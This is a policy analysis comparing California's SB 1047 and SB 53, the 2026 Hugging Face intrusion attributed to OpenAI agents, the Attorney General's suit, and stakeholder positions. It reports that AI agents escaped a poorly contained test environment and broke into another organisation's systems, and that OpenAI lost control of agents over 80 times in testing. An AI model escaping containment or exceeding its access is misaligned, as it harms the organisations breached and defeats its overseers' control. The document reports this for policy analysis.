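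SB 1047 also set a shorter deadline. A developer had to report within 72 hours of learning of an incident, or of learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. Counting from July 21, when OpenAI announced the intrusion, the report would have been due by July 24. A 15-day limit would have run until August 5. SB 1047's deadline could have fallen well before the announcement, because Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The report would also have gone to the Attorney General, who could sue, rather than to an emergency agency.

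A mandatory report might have added little for this intrusion, since both companies disclosed it. The rule matters more for events that companies do not disclose. According to the Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state obtained that figure through an investigation after the intrusion. A broader reporting rule might have produced at least some of the information earlier.

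It is less clear how SB 1047's other duties would have applied. Its ban on unreasonably risky models did not cover use exclusively for training or "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI would have argued that a hacking test was a reasonable evaluation, while the state could have replied that running one in a poorly contained environment was not reasonable. The duty to take reasonable care that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm had no such exception, so the state could also have relied on that.

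### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the intrusion. The complaint's caption cites two older California laws: the unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and a public nuisance statute, which lets the state act against conditions that endanger the community. The caption doesn't cite SB 53, but the act could still play a role, because plaintiffs can use a violation of another statute to show that a business practice is unlawful.

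Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and failed to follow its internal policies. He also says that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and answered his subpoenas mostly with material already public. Some of this resembles conduct that SB 53 prohibits, such as making misleading statements about managing risk. But SB 53's ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk or the company's framework, while the unfair competition law covers all deceptive business practices.

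Existing law also allows remedies that are not in SB 53. Under SB 53 alone, the Attorney General can seek only a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the risky ones.

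OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. That last claim contradicts Bonta's account of the subpoenas, and the court may have to decide which is accurate.

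The suit is possible because SB 53 says its duties add to those under existing law and do not limit existing rights or remedies. SB 1047 had a similar clause. Private groups are also suing under existing law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants.

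Neither suit has to meet a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. But the state must persuade a court that a public nuisance law with no specific rules for AI applies to how a company tests its software. SB 1047 would have given Bonta a duty to enforce that was written for this purpose, though he would have had to connect OpenAI's failures to an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

### The yearly review

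Newsom's office responded to criticism after the intrusion by telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." But the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations, first due by January 1, 2027, only have to cover the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Those three definitions concern whom the law covers. Whether OpenAI had to report depended on two others, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident".

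From the same date, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymized information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the office keeps to its reading of the threshold, the report will not have to cover the Hugging Face intrusion. The Legislature can amend any of the definitions. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

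## How critics and supporters of SB 1047 responded to SB 53

AI companies fought SB 53 less publicly than SB 1047. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, from September 2025, opponents took most of their complaints to Wiener's office rather than to the press. In 2024 opponents had warned that liability would stifle small companies and, misleadingly, that developers could go to jail when other people misused their products. A year later they warned instead of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Critics who softened generally cited the new duties and said little about the new threshold.

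The September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection includes a register of formal positions on SB 53.

| Who | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 register, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leaned in favour | Support |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Not listed |
| Meta and Google | Raised concerns | Not listed |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Not listed |
| CalChamber and TechNet | Opposed | Oppose unless amended |
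| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed |
| Encode and Economic Security California Action | Supported | Sponsors |
| Center for AI Safety | Supported | Not listed |

A company missing from the register may still have lobbied in private or through a trade group. The committee also cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the September 5 amendments.

### Anthropic

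In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. It wanted to replace "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with a "deterrence model", meaning fewer rules about what a developer must do in advance and stronger consequences if its precautions fail. Legislators adopted many of the changes it requested. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this.

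The company especially liked that developers would have to be honest about their safety protocols, and that the quality of a protocol would affect the developer's liability if someone misused its model. It still worried about auditors judging "reasonable care", injunctions before any harm occurred, identity checks on cloud customers, short deadlines for reporting incidents, and whistleblower rules that people could abuse.

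SB 53 dropped or softened everything on that list. It also dropped the link between protocols and liability that Anthropic had praised. In the same 2024 letter, Anthropic had warned that under transparency rules alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. Anthropic suggested adding stronger liability, private regulators or insurance rules.

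Anthropic supported SB 53. In a letter that the committee reprinted, it praised the bill for using disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts." Anthropic had been less critical of SB 1047 in 2024, when it told Newsom that the burden of compliance was feasible and that companies could decide the details of their own protocols. The company also argued that without SB 53, competition might push laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

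The penalty for breaking a published framework addresses part of Anthropic's 2024 warning, but a company can still publish a weak framework and follow it, which Anthropic's support letter doesn't discuss. The letter paraphrases the definition of catastrophic risk as covering "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages", without giving figures. The duties seem to have mattered more to Anthropic than the exact threshold.

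### OpenAI

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener, sent the same day Anthropic wrote to Newsom. It supported the aim of safe development but argued that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. It also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers and companies might leave California.

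According to Longterm Wiki's summary of his press release, Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision. He was nearly right, as OpenAI objected to giving enforcement to the Attorney General and a state board, but not to the testing, the shutdown capability or the $500 million figure.

A year later the company's global affairs chief, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to have California treat developers as compliant with state law if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. He also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could bear more easily. His letter does not mention SB 53.

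Transformer interpreted the proposal as permission to ignore California's rules. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage suspected that OpenAI's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". Lehane's concern about duplicate reporting was fair, and the final law partly addresses it by allowing the Office of Emergency Services to accept federal rules that are at least as strict, but not the European code.

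OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 on August 21, 2026, two years to the day after it had opposed SB 1047. It had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion a month earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes it as the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the two amendments it wanted:

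- Developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", meaning behaviour that could get past another organization's security and put its confidential information at risk.
- Developers would need stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, "to prevent frontier models from circumventing internal security controls".

On September 9, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, added a third request, that a developer be required to notify another organization promptly in writing if its model breaks through that organization's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys the organization's protected systems or confidential information. He also endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405, two California bills on independent safety assessors and AI auditors, and said that OpenAI had reconsidered some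 bills because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

None of these requests would change the definition of catastrophic risk. But the new duties would apply to break-ins regardless of casualties or damage, so they would cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. In that sense, OpenAI came closer than any other company to admitting that SB 53 misses important events. Its proposals would still not require a report to California, because the written notice would go to the hacked organization and Lehane wanted a federal requirement to report other serious incidents.

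Lehane also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. That may describe its position in 2026, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company lobbied against the bill in 2025. Engadget dates OpenAI's opposition to 2024, when the bill was SB 1047.

Some observers suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, an AI control systems company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he added that the safeguards might also be necessary. The cost to smaller companies depends on whether legislators apply the new duties to every frontier developer or only to large ones.

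### Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz

The Indian news site ThePrint reported in August 2024 that Google and Meta had sent Wiener letters of concern about SB 1047. Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development. By September 2025, Meta was more positive about SB 53. Its spokesperson Jim Cullinan said in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* that the company wanted regulation to balance safeguards with innovation and that SB 53 was "a step in that direction", with room for improvement.

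That was friendlier than anything Meta had said about SB 1047, but it was not an endorsement. Meta had also just launched Meta California, a super PAC (a political fund with no limit on its spending). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed another, Leading the Future. In Transformer's view, both existed to discourage AI regulation.

Andreessen Horowitz had made the most detailed legal case against SB 1047. In a letter to Wiener on August 2, 2024, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that:

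- the $100 million training-cost threshold would not protect start-ups, because many had already raised more than that to train models;
- executives would have to certify hard-to-predict risks under penalty of perjury;
- start-ups that relied on someone else's model could suddenly lose it if the Attorney General forced a shutdown;
- federal law already prohibits weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks;
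- the bill would unconstitutionally burden trade between states.

The thresholds the firm criticized here were for training cost and computing power. They determined who the bill covered, not how much damage counted as critical harm. Legislators addressed some of the firm's criticisms later that month, for example by removing the criminal penalties.

SB 53 removed most of the other grounds for complaint. It does not require developers to build in a way to shut down their models, and it exempts start-ups with little revenue from the heavier duties. The constitutional objection could still apply, though more weakly, since a requirement to publish documents burdens interstate trade less than a ban on releasing a model. The firm's absence from the register is consistent with this change, but it does not show that the firm approved of SB 53.

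### Researchers and members of Congress

The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed SB 1047 and then co-led Newsom's Working Group. Transformer found it ironic that the group's recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed, apart from liability, which the group hardly discussed. When Newsom signed SB 53, Li and her co-leaders gave it qualified approval. Their principles concerned transparency and verification, so whatever small shift she made was also about the bills' duties.

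Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House AI adviser, had been a prominent critic of SB 1047, but he told TechCrunch that SB 53 was a "victory for reasonable voices". He told Transformer that requiring AI companies to disclose how they reduce biological risks would not make the average American trust them more, but "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing."

Eight California Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom in August 2024 to oppose SB 1047: Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Scott Peters. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Speaker of the Assembly why they objected to the bill. They thought that the science of testing AI models was too immature to support such a restrictive law, that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models, and that Congress should take the lead. To prevent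 attacks with biological or chemical weapons, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make the weapons.

They also said they would support SB 1047's public computing cluster, whistleblower protections and public reporting requirements. SB 53 kept versions of all three and dropped most of the rest. None of the eight appears in the SB 53 register, which is almost entirely organizations, but the law closely resembles what Lofgren and Eshoo had said they could accept.

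Lofgren and Khanna told Mission Local in September 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, that they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Most of the others declined to comment or did not respond. Khanna blamed the intrusion on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for achieving goals, and wanted a federal institute to regulate the method. As of September 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law.

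### The trade groups' objections

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote jointly to the committee after the September amendments. They acknowledged that the bill had improved but still opposed it unless legislators changed it further.

The groups mainly argued that the law should focus on the risk a model poses, not the size of the company that made it. They cited DeepSeek and quoted the Working Group's warning against thresholds based on the developer. This is a good objection, and the Legislature largely conceded it in the law's findings. But the groups overstated the problem when they wrote that SB 53 covered only models from companies with at least $500 million in revenue, because smaller frontier developers still have the basic duties.

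Removing the revenue test would not necessarily bring in a company like DeepSeek, because its model would still have to exceed the computing threshold. Some of the industry criticised the revenue exemption, which legislators had widened by raising the threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee lists that increase among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations could propose criteria that measure what a model can do.

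The groups also wanted the law to state that a developer has no obligations for a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially modified. SB 53 partly meets this request by counting only the original developer's own later training towards the computing threshold. But it contains no general exemption for modified models, so a company that releases an open model may still have to consider how others could modify it.

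The groups' complaint about subjective terms concerned SB 53's protection for certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. They argued that researchers will often disagree about what that phrase means. They preferred California's general whistleblower law, although the Working Group had warned that such laws can fail to cover conduct that is dangerous but legal. The phrase is vague, but it sometimes has to be, because an employee who waits for certainty may be too late to warn anyone. This complaint was the closest the groups came to criticising the definition of catastrophic risk, and they did not mention its figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

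They feared that criminals or foreign governments would steal the internal risk summaries that large developers send to the state. SB 53 exempts those summaries from public records requests and requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to staff who need it. Developers can also redact trade secrets and security details from their public documents, but they must explain why. The wording of the statute cannot guarantee that the office will keep the summaries safe.

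Finally, the groups objected to the penalties, calling $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asking for at least 60 days to correct violations. But $1 million is the maximum, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. A developer can also amend an incident report if it learns more after filing it.

A general 60-day grace period would have let a company publish nothing until the state noticed, then avoid a penalty by complying. The groups had a stronger case for leniency on minor technical mistakes. A short grace period limited to those would have done the public little harm, but SB 53 doesn't include one.

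Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, was less patient with the industry's objections. "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy," he told Transformer.

### Supporters who accepted less

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener complained in a statement from his office that companies' voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". SB 53 partly addressed that complaint. In a September 2025 press release, Wiener's office presented the bill as writing those commitments into law.

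Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53 and continued to do so after legislators removed the audits. The register also lists support from the state's labour federation, Common Sense Media, the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. It does not list Yoshua Bengio or Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI who had backed SB 1047, but the committee drew on the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio led, for its account of the risks.

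Other observers thought the bill had given up too much in order to pass. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying had weakened the bill and that it had traded away safety and liability provisions. Transformer judged that enforcement had become more "trust" than "verify", since the state would depend heavily on insiders to reveal that a company was breaking its promises. It also thought published safety policies could benefit people who later sue over harm from AI, by helping a judge or jury decide what counts as reasonable care in the industry, even though SB 53 does not impose that standard itself.

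Wiener was still defending the compromise in February 2026. In Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026), he rejected the charge that SB 53 lets companies "grade their own homework", arguing that the public and outside experts can grade what companies publish. He thought it was too soon to judge the law's success. The same month, he said the law would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

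Wiener's emphasis changed after the Hugging Face intrusion. Mission Local reported in September that Wiener, AI safety experts and a former OpenAI employee now considered it a mistake (the reporter's word) to have scuttled SB 1047. Wiener said of the risks he had warned about, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong." He has not disowned SB 53. That same month, his office's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* counted it among the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety.

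Calvin told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let California begin setting up mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent loss of control. The former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. An annual audit might well have missed agents that escaped between visits, but it would have been independent. OpenAI chose to let outside researchers investigate the intrusion, but it limited them to 18 days of activity, even though it had detected irregularities well before then. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could not have set such limits as easily for an auditor required by law.

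Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the committee that approved an earlier version of SB 53 by 10 votes to 0. At the August 2026 hearing on the intrusion, she said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met SB 53's thresholds for reporting an incident when the law passed. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

In a step beyond both bills, Wiener and the sponsors of similar laws in New York and Illinois asked AI companies on September 3 to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with outsiders verifying that they do. He did not call for a complete pause, noting that anyone can already download and alter many open models. Mission Local reported that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had given his congressional campaign hundreds of thousands of dollars.

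On September 18, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order asks experts to consider independent audits and a "kill switch" for shutting down AI models, but does not yet require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. In November, voters elected Wiener to Congress, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*. He will take the seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047.
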